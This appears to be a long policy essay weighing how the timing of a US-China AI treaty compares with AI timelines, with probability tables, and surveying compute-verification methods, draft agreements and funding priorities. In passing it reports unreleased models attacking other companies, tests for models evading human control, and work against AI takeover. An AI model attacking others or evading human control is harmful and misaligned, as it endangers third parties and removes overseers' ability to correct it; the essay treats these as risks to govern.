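Each σ measures how widely a distribution spreads on a logarithmic scale. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. The treaty comes in time when ln *T* − ln *L* is above zero. Because *T* and *L* are independent and lognormal, their logarithms are normally distributed, and so is the difference between them.

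In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Oliver Guest gives a 90% interval of two to eight years for an AI agreement, which implies a σL of 0.42. For the broad timeline, a median of 12 years and a σT of 1.08 match Ord's median and the lower end of his interval. They also give a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to his one in five.

The short timeline assumes a median of 2 years and a σT of 0.7, which puts 80% of the probability between late 2027 and late 2031. It is a little slower than the November forecast because AI may need some time to change the world after it can do every office job.

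For a lead time of 4 years on the broad timeline, the difference between the logarithms is 1.10 and the combined spread is 1.16. Dividing the difference by the spread gives 0.95, and Φ(0.95) is about 83%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Median lead time | Broad timeline | Short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 80% |
| 2 years | 94% | 50% |
| 4 years | 83% | 20% |
| 7.5 years | 66% | 5% |
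| 10 years | 56% | 2% |
| 20 years | 33% | 0.2% |

These curves are illustrations, not forecasts. The broad curve has a thinner tail than Ord's. It gives a 10% chance that AI arrives after more than 48 years, while Ord gives the same chance to more than 100 years, so his figure for a 20-year treaty would be a few percentage points higher. The short curve may allow too much time before AI arrives. If its median were one year, the chance for a 4-year lead time would fall from 20% to about 4%.

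The argument from lead times is much stronger on the short timeline. A treaty that took as long as the chemical weapons ban, seven and a half years from agreement on the principle, would have a two-in-three chance of being in time on the broad timeline and a one-in-twenty chance on the short one. For a donor who thinks the two timelines are equally likely, a 4-year treaty has about a 51% chance of being in time, and about four-fifths of that chance comes from the broad timeline.

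The table covers only timing, not the chance that a treaty never happens. Guest's estimate of about four years starts from a risk awareness moment, not from today, and he gave serious talks only a 40% chance even after such a moment. Multiplying by that 40% lowers the 83% to 33% and the 20% to 8%.

An earlier attempt at this calculation, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* (2023), used Guest's four years and added six to twelve months for inspectors to start work. (CHARTS is Guest's name for the limits on training runs he had in mind.) It gave at least a 40% chance that an agreement would come soon enough. It also suggested that by about two years before transformative AI, people may depend so heavily on AI systems that an agreement can no longer restrain them. The formula leaves this out. If a treaty starts working exactly four years from now, moving the deadline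 two years earlier cuts its chance of being in time from 85% to 74% on the broad timeline, and from 16% to 6% on the short one.

### How much comes from slow worlds

According to the four-step argument, governance money pays off only in slow worlds, where transformative AI arrives after 2040. The same curves show how much of the payoff comes from those worlds. The simplest method is to fix the date of the treaty and calculate what share of its chance of being in time comes from slow worlds.

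| Treaty works after | Broad: in time | Broad: share from after 2040 | Short: in time | Short: share from after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 85% | 52% | 16% | 2% |
| 7.5 years | 67% | 66% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 years | 57% | 78% | 1% | 25% |
| 14 years | 44% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |

For a treaty with a 4-year lead time, on the broad timeline, about half of the payoff comes from worlds where AI progress is slow and half from the 2030s. Someone who holds the short timeline should expect almost none of the payoff to come from after 2040, because arrival that late is so unlikely. They may still decide against funding the treaty because its total payoff is small.

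"Slow" can also mean slower than a particular person expects. On the short timeline, a 4-year treaty pays off only if AI takes at least twice as long as the median. In this sense, any project whose lead time exceeds the median, including a long programme of safety research, pays off only if AI progress is slow.

### Bringing a treaty forward by a year

A grant is rarely responsible for a whole treaty, although the calculations so far assume it is. The superpowers determined most of the timing of the nuclear and chemical agreements, and preparation mainly saved time once they were willing to agree. It is more realistic to assume that a grant brings forward an agreement that would have happened anyway.

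Suppose a treaty would start working in year 4 and a grant moves it to year 3. If transformative AI arrives before year 3, the treaty is too late with or without the grant. If AI arrives after year 4, the treaty is in time either way. The grant matters to the outcome only if AI arrives between the two dates, so its gain is

P(*T* < 4) − P(*T* < 3).

The gain is about 5 percentage points on the broad timeline and about 12 on the short one. The grant is worth more than twice as much if AI progress is fast, because more of the probability falls in that one year. For a treaty that moves from year 20 to year 19, the gain is about 2 points on the broad timeline and almost nothing on the short one.

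A grant that brings about a treaty that wouldn't otherwise exist has the opposite pattern, because it matters whenever AI arrives after the treaty starts working. Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance of existing and would start working in year 4. One grant raises that chance to 25%. Another leaves it at 20% but brings the date forward by a year. The table shows how much each grant raises the chance of having a treaty in time.

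| Effect of the grant | Broad timeline | Short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of a treaty from 20% to 25% | 4.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Brings the treaty forward from year 4 to year 3 | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |

The 20% and 25% are invented, but the reversal depends little on them. Spending that creates a treaty is mostly useful if AI arrives later, while spending that speeds up a treaty already within reach is most useful if AI arrives soon. Drafting texts and testing inspection methods mainly speed treaties up. They may also make a treaty more likely, though that effect is harder to show. The joint test-site experiment of 1988, for example, probably helped win over the US Senate.

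The calculation treats a treaty as worthless if it is a day late and gives no extra credit for rules that start a year earlier. It therefore understates the value of getting a treaty sooner in worlds where AI progress is slow. The ozone treaty came in time, but an earlier one would have prevented more emissions.

### When fast progress shortens the talks

The formula assumes that the lead time doesn't depend on the speed of AI progress. But rapid progress may frighten governments into negotiating, and Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have helped restart the talks between the United States and China in 2026.

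If the developments that make AI arrive soon also cut the median lead time from four years to two, the chance of success on the short timeline rises from 20% to 50%. This gain depends on the shorter median. If fast AI only tends to coincide with fast talks, and slow AI with slow talks, while both medians stay the same, the chance falls to about 13%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the lead time and the time until AI arrives. When the median lead time is longer than the median time until AI arrives, a treaty succeeds mostly when talks happen to be quick and AI happens to be slow, and the correlation makes that combination rarer.

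Fear might not halve the time a treaty takes, since the fast agreements after past crises were narrow. Rapid progress could also lengthen the talks, because a country that thinks it is about to win has less reason to accept a limit. So far, rapid progress has led to talks but no limit on training.

### Agreements that start working in parts

A treaty can also deliver its value in stages. Haydn Belfield, who in 2022 disputed simeon_c's view of governments, has since proposed four institutions for frontier AI, including domestic regulation and counterparts of the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he accepts that building them may take years or decades, but he expects the work to proceed in increments and argues that the first steps have already happened. Governments could tie access to advanced chips to each step,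 which would give countries a reason to join before the system is complete.

Suppose a full regime takes ten years, but a quarter of its value comes after one year, from something like incident reporting, and another quarter after four years, from shared testing and some inspections. The remaining half comes at the end. If all the value came in year ten, the expected share of it would be 57% on the broad timeline and 1% on the short one. With the earlier steps, those shares rise to 74% and about 25%.

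Nearly all of the improvement on the short timeline comes from counting the first year's incident reporting as a quarter of a full treaty, so the result depends on whether that value is right. It might be right for accidents and misuse, but it is probably far too high for a race between two governments, because reporting incidents restrains neither of them. The IAEA carried out no inspections in its first five years, so early steps may provide little protection. The early safeguards on American-supplied reactors in Japan are the better precedent, because they gave real protection years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

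### Agreements that delay AI

Some treaties would delay *T*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed their draft agreement to halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research, while leaving people free to use existing AI. An agreement like that only needs to take effect before dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived, and if it works, it gives later work more time.

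*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed account of how this might go. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in "the nick of time". The deal makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country accepts that the other could destroy its computing hardware. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

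In the formula, the 2029 deal has a lead time of two to three years and adds ten years to *T*. Preparing inspectors, setting technical standards and doing safety research could then take most of the 2030s.

An interim halt could therefore give a slow treaty time to take effect. On the short timeline, a full regime that takes seven and a half years has only a 3% chance of being in time. If two governments can agree on a temporary halt that starts in year 2 and holds until the regime is ready, the chance rises to 50%, because the regime is then too late only if AI arrives before the halt begins. But the halt would have to last five and a half years, and in Li Gan's illustrative model, a pause stopped being worth policing after 19 to 32 months. If the halt delays AI by only 32 months, the chance falls to about 10%. Almost all of the benefit depends on how long the halt can last, which in turn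 depends on verification.

The scenario's politics are another weak point. One reader of the group's announcement objected that American politicians would first have to accept the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence, and might respond by taking over the companies instead. The scenario's dates also no longer fit the group's own forecast. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, a deal in 2029 could be too late. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) now recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating with China.

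A company can also delay its own work without a treaty. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced such a delay on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

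It may be commercially, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. On the short timeline, a three-day delay would raise the chance that a treaty in year 4 arrives in time by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Rules about how companies use new models could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a similar delay for superintelligence. The delay is modest because researchers would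 keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree partly because both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, which the project has just had to revise after a large surprise.

Delaying AI by a year has the same effect on the formula as bringing a treaty forward by a year, since only the gap between the two dates matters. A delay of 126 days would raise the chance that a treaty in year 4 is in time from 16% to 19% on the short timeline. Unlike a faster treaty, a delay would also help every other project with the same deadline, including safety research. So domestic rules and company restraint that delay AI can make treaty work more valuable, though they can also compete with it for money.

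Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much delay the world needs. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. Treaties matter less if Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but even a slow treaty may be necessary if Lifland is right, because nothing faster could provide enough delay.

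### What others would do anyway

The formula counts success in a slow world at full value, which overstates how much difference a donor's contribution makes there. The researcher Michael Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any draw might be the one people need. The longer AI takes, the more draws there will be, and the more likely it is that somebody else would have drawn the same idea later.

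The claim that governance is mainly a bet on slow progress is weaker if others would eventually do some of the work anyway. Suppose they would have done half of it in worlds where AI arrives after 2040. For a 4-year treaty on the broad timeline, the slow worlds' share of the payoff then falls from 52% to 36%, and the total payoff falls from 85% to 62%. Ord similarly says that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later. He thinks that in some cases this affects a project's value more than the risk of its being too late does.

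But having time does not guarantee that others will do the work. Governments had most of the 1970s to hold trial inspections at chemical plants, but many held their first ones only after 1987. Dickens's discount probably applies better to an attractive research field than to dull preparation for a treaty that nobody expects.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens also built a toy model of how fast donors should spend. Donors start with a fixed sum and decide each decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. The arrival date of artificial general intelligence and the amount of research needed to make it safe both follow lognormal distributions. If donors have paid for enough research when it arrives, they can enjoy whatever money is left, and otherwise everyone dies.

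In the model, shorter timelines do call for faster spending, though the effect is smaller than one might guess. With a median arrival date around 2050, donors should spend at most about 3% of their money a year. With a median only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade. With a median of a hundred years, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. These rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version it had none, and the best plan was sometimes to spend everything.

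Dickens lists the assumption that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale. For treaties, this is his most doubtful assumption, because donors cannot instantly turn money into trial inspections, experienced negotiators or a working inspectorate. Under his assumption, the only downside of waiting is the chance that AI arrives first. But if a treaty has a lead time of ten years, money that a donor keeps invested until 2036 cannot produce a working treaty before 2046, even if both governments are eager to sign.

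## Which governance work can pay off before a treaty exists?

Much governance work can pay off before any treaty exists. A company can change its own rules within weeks, and California, Britain and the United States each got an AI law or a testing institute working in one to two years. Effective AI governance needs treaties mainly for limits that one country will accept only if its rival does too. Even those limits depend on earlier work, especially work on ways to check compliance.

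| Work | Time to first use | What it produces | Who must act next | What is left without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies and incident reporting | Weeks to a year | Internal rules, safety plans, accident reports | Company executives | Nearly everything, as long as companies stick to it |
| Domestic law and agency staffing | 1–2 years, longer for a big law | Legal duties and government testers | Legislatures and agencies | Nearly everything |
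| Draft agreements | Months to write | Treaty text | Governments willing to negotiate | Ideas for domestic law |
| Expert dialogues | Months to a first meeting | Shared testing methods and contacts | Officials on both sides | Better testing in each country |
| Verification research | Months to several years | Sensors, monitoring devices, inspection methods | Data centre owners, chip makers, governments | Tools for auditors and security teams |
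| Training people | One to several years | Engineers, inspectors, negotiators | Employers | Skills they can use in related jobs |
| New institutions | About a year for a national one, often far longer for an international one | Staff, rules, inspections | One government, or many | A lot from a national institute, little from an international inspectorate |

The times for drafts, dialogues and training are rough guesses.

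### Company rules, laws and agencies

Company policy is the fastest kind of governance because no legislature or foreign rival has to agree to it. IFP wants AI companies to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does and how often people review that work. This would give governments some warning if research began to speed up sharply. But a company can drop a voluntary rule as easily as it adopted it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which leading companies rushed out products or fell short of their promises to invest in safety.

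Laws take longer to pass but are harder to abandon. American law still has large gaps. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its unreleased models' attacks on other companies in July. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use was involved. Another bill would strengthen whistleblower protections. A funder can pay for technical advice on bills like these, and the resulting laws would be useful even if China never signs an agreement.

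Agencies also need people who understand the technology. IFP recommends a staff of 184 for CAISI, the American testing institute, and wants some of them to work inside the leading AI companies. These staff could test models for the US government now and advise negotiators later if a treaty became feasible.

If domestic rules slow down only American companies, Chinese companies may catch up, and American politicians know this. The two countries could agree to slow down together, but IFP thinks that with today's tools they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

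### What verification would check

The hardware firm Amodo gives three examples of claims that a country or company might want to prove: that a set of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, that the model in use is the one that passed agreed safety tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must also rule out hidden data centres, since perfect monitoring of the declared ones would be useless if a country trained its best model elsewhere.

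Most proposals focus on chips because chips are physical. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, says that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Training at this scale takes large data centres, which are much easier to find than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes an agreement that would set the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors would have to account for everything beyond it. The paper leaves out consumer graphics chips, which could be a serious gap. The most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

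Measuring the power that chips draw is one way to check how they are being used. Training and inference tend to draw electricity in different patterns, so a meter can show roughly what a chip is doing without revealing the model or its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this with measurements from an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. The signal is coarse, which protects secrets but also leaves room for a cheater to disguise one kind of work as another.

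Network taps give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed facility that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the calculations and report only whether the work was allowed.

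Checking a small sample can be enough. Suppose the inspector re-runs one job in a thousand and a cheat needs to run 5,000 forbidden jobs. If a re-run always exposes a forbidden job, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A cheat who needs only 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of being discovered. That may still deter a government that would face serious consequences if caught.

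False alarms are a harder problem. In the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in a million, the two governments would have at least one false alarm a day to argue about. Cankaya therefore wants them to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from a violation. The agreement would collapse if they treated every fault as cheating, but excusing every mismatch as a fault would let either government cheat without consequences.

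Some AI chips also have security features, known as confidential computing, that can produce signed proof of which software and model they have loaded. This proof is convenient, but an inspector who relies on it has to trust the company that made the chip. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's chip makers that much.

Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. The last three need little new technology, so governments could start using them almost at once. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A violator could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them.

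### How long verification would take to build

Harack and colleagues compared what states could verify in 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard, for example that developers could spread training over many small data centres, that better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed, and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work.

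They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of effort, and perhaps within "a few years". States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. Rules on AI-enabled weapons were nearly impossible to verify in 2025 and would still be difficult to verify after five years, because armies will not let foreigners study their weapons closely.

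In the Oxford estimates, devices outside the chip, such as network taps, might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design and produce new chips and then wait for them to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. Cankaya aims for a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months using parts that factories already make, but nobody has yet built the whole system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one mechanism it rates as highly feasible would take one to two years to develop.

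The pilots of 2026 are small. Amodo is building a system with network taps and recomputation on a single rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The project will try to verify where the chips are, how their owner is using them and which model they have loaded. The institute runs a red team, which tries to defeat the system, and Lucid does not see the team's plans in advance. The results will be published even if the system fails.

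Lucid Computing says the pilot will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a data centre with 100,000 chips, more than 6,000 times as many as the pilot uses. The pilot also can't detect chips that their owner has not declared. It should still show which methods survive competent attackers, and this kind of testing is one of the least developed parts of the field.

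| What would be ready | Estimated time | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Add-on system made from existing parts | Weeks or months to deploy, as a goal | Cankaya |
| Devices outside the chip | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Tested pilot on 16 chips | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Rules for data centres, verified at scale | A few years | Harack and colleagues |
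| New features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

The short estimates are probably too optimistic about when a government could rely on the equipment. Building a network tap may well take only months, but Lucid has allowed a year and a half to build and attack a system on 16 chips, and a rival state would attack a real one much harder. A usable but imperfect system would more likely take two or three years of well-funded work.

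IFP says that even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to pay for shared test hardware, prizes and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP thinks the consortium would probably need the US government to get the leading companies to cooperate.

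Some of this work would happen without a treaty. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026. Participants paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because current methods seem able to do it and customers may want it. With such proof, an auditor could confirm that a company is using the model it submitted for testing, and the company could detect tampering by an insider. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype.

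Most of the mechanisms that would suit a treaty still need research, and those that people can already deploy would help a treaty only a little, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a readiness gap. At the workshop, proving how much computing went into a training run was still mainly a topic for future research. Philanthropists have good reason to fund the treaty-specific work, since companies have little commercial incentive to do so.

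Verification could also help with existing policies. The United States bans sales of its best chips to whole countries, partly because it cannot see how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could check this, American companies might be able to sell more chips without giving up the bans' security aims.

### Draft agreements

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic calculations), and an international body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

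These limits would stop companies from training new models anywhere near the size of today's best. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because otherwise developers could make more capable models without using more computing power. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, which would make monitoring easier. Interviewing that many scientists about their work would still be a large intrusion.

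*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. National institutes could start on much of this without a treaty, whereas MIRI's ban makes little sense for one country alone.

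The two drafts differ on what audits can achieve. The MIRI draft assumes that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so an auditor could not certify it. Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests are immature and cannot prove a model safe, but they think the tests can improve while the treaty is running. If MIRI is right about how hard alignment is, auditors under the Scholefield treaty might approve a dangerous model. MIRI's ban would hold back medicines and other benefits for decades, for little gain if alignment is easier than MIRI believes.

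A draft treaty takes little time or money to write, and the 1955 American draft for the IAEA shows how useful one can be once governments want a deal. But the US government was already negotiating with its allies when it produced that draft, whereas MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will yet for its own. Until there is, a draft is mainly useful for exposing hard questions, such as who approves a training run, early enough for people to work on them.

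### Dialogues, training and new institutions

Dialogues between experts are another cheap way to prepare. For example, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November, twelve Chinese and Western authors discuss how the two countries might turn general aims into claims that inspectors can check. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper is not binding, but negotiators will find it easier to use a list of options that experts from both countries have already discussed.

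The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers methods of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the United States and China could share. Unofficial meetings could cover the less sensitive parts. If talks then collapsed, each country would still have better tests. Going further would require officials to take up the results. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed on a channel, which might serve this purpose. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more complete structure, with a coordinating group above separate groups of officials, companies and cybersecurity experts. It would start in phases and borrow its format from the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea.

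Training people takes longer and is hard to speed up in an emergency. An experienced chip engineer can move into verification within months if somebody pays for it, and the organisers of the May workshop were offering quick research grants for that purpose. Someone still at school is at least ten years away from negotiating treaties. Forethought therefore expects outreach to students to be worth much less if companies automate AI research by 2027 than if they do so by 2035 or 2045. It makes a similar claim about building a strong AI safety field in China.

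New international institutions usually come last and may do little at first, as with the IAEA. A funder could still help with smaller pieces of the work. For example, Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states build and guard a neutral data centre together, where tests could be run on secret data that neither side could read. Engineers can work on the design now. The building would have little use if no treaty followed, so it makes sense to delay construction until governments show interest.

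### Can work for long timelines wait?

Oscar Delaney points out an asymmetry that favours work for short timelines. A funder who prepares for AI to arrive soon will have time to switch to long-timeline work if it doesn't, but one who prepares for late arrival won't have time to change plans if AI arrives soon. Delaney lists this as one consideration among many and does not claim to know how they add up.

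The argument works well for anything people can do quickly at the end, such as updating a draft treaty, but it fails for work that needs many steps done in order, an exception Delaney also makes. For example, engineers have to build a network tap before a red team can attack it, then fix the flaws it finds before anyone installs the tap in thousands of racks.

If a usable verification system takes three years to build, then, as with a treaty, starting a year later would cut its chance of being ready in time by about 12 percentage points on the short timeline and 5 on the broad one. This is consistent with Delaney's view that delay does more damage on the short timeline, but it also makes verification urgent work, although people often treat it as part of long-term diplomacy.

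In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor compare how much good an effort would do if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They find that work to prevent AI takeover has the highest leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work towards the short end and funding towards the long end. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing an AI-assisted coup, has the highest leverage, they say, on timelines of 10 years or more.

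Part of the reasoning is that preventing takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The paper estimates the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a handful of people seizing control of nearly everything. By these estimates, the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The 2027 scenario is worth less because sudden progress makes a seizure of power more likely, and the 2045 scenario because authoritarian countries have more influence.

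Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The authors think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve the larger cut. They doubt that funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Longer timelines make other work to improve the future more valuable, mainly because humanity is then more likely to survive to enjoy the improvement.

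Forethought presents this as a rough note, and the authors have limited confidence in it. They write that they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made the estimates on a different day. MacAskill's figures for the value of the future are also between a third and a fifth of Taylor's, although both rank 2035 first.

The note also leaves out how likely each scenario is. A funder who thinks automation is twice as likely in 2027 as in 2035, and who could reduce risk equally in both cases, should concentrate on 2027 despite the lower leverage. Some funders will think this after the AI Futures Project's November forecast. For them, the best governance work is in companies and national agencies, along with any verification equipment that engineers can install quickly. A funder who considers a broader range of dates plausible has good reason to fund the slower parts of verification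 too.

In 2023, Guest advised preparing for an agreement without yet campaigning for one. He suggested that in each of the next two years, about eight of the roughly 100 people then working on AI governance should work on strategy, develop concrete proposals and watch for an opening. That figure excluded work on monitoring how people use computing power, which he considered extremely valuable. A serious push for an agreement would take 20 to 30 people, so he thought it made sense only if a large part of the field joined in.

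He made an exception for rare openings, such as world leaders showing serious interest in an AI safety agreement. The talks between Trump and Xi in late 2026 come closer to such an opening than anything in 2023 did, though they have produced no limit on training. A few more people should probably work on proposals now, but the case for moving a quarter of the field is still weak.

### The risk of preparing the wrong thing

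Early work can lock in the wrong standards. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals whose lowest computing thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Because algorithms keep improving, some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a rule and still not reduce the danger, because nobody has settled which technical rules would reduce it.

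This is a strong objection to writing a particular number into law for ten years, but a much weaker one to building a tap or training an inspector, because both can serve many different rules. Lucid Computing expects its test methods to stay useful whichever claims a future agreement covers. However, fifty people who try to keep every option open may not finish any of them. Cankaya argues that with so little time the field must make some bets, and that it lacks a shared idea of what to build.

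Monitoring equipment could also do harm, because a government could use it to steal secrets or to control who may build AI. IFP wants any early policy to have benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Incident reporting and shared test hardware meet both conditions fairly easily, but they would be harder to meet for an agency with the power to switch off data centres.

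Prepared plans may go unused. MIRI says that its agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it today but that further advances in AI would weaken it, so a draft can become outdated before anyone uses it. Hardware can too, because companies replace their chips every few years. Suppose a $30 million test cluster has only a one-in-five chance of ever contributing to an agreement. A funder who values that contribution at more than $150 million should still pay for the cluster, and $150 million is less than two years of the budget that IFP wants for CAISI. The same $30 million is harder to justify for a tenth draft treaty, because the first few drafts have already raised most of the questions.
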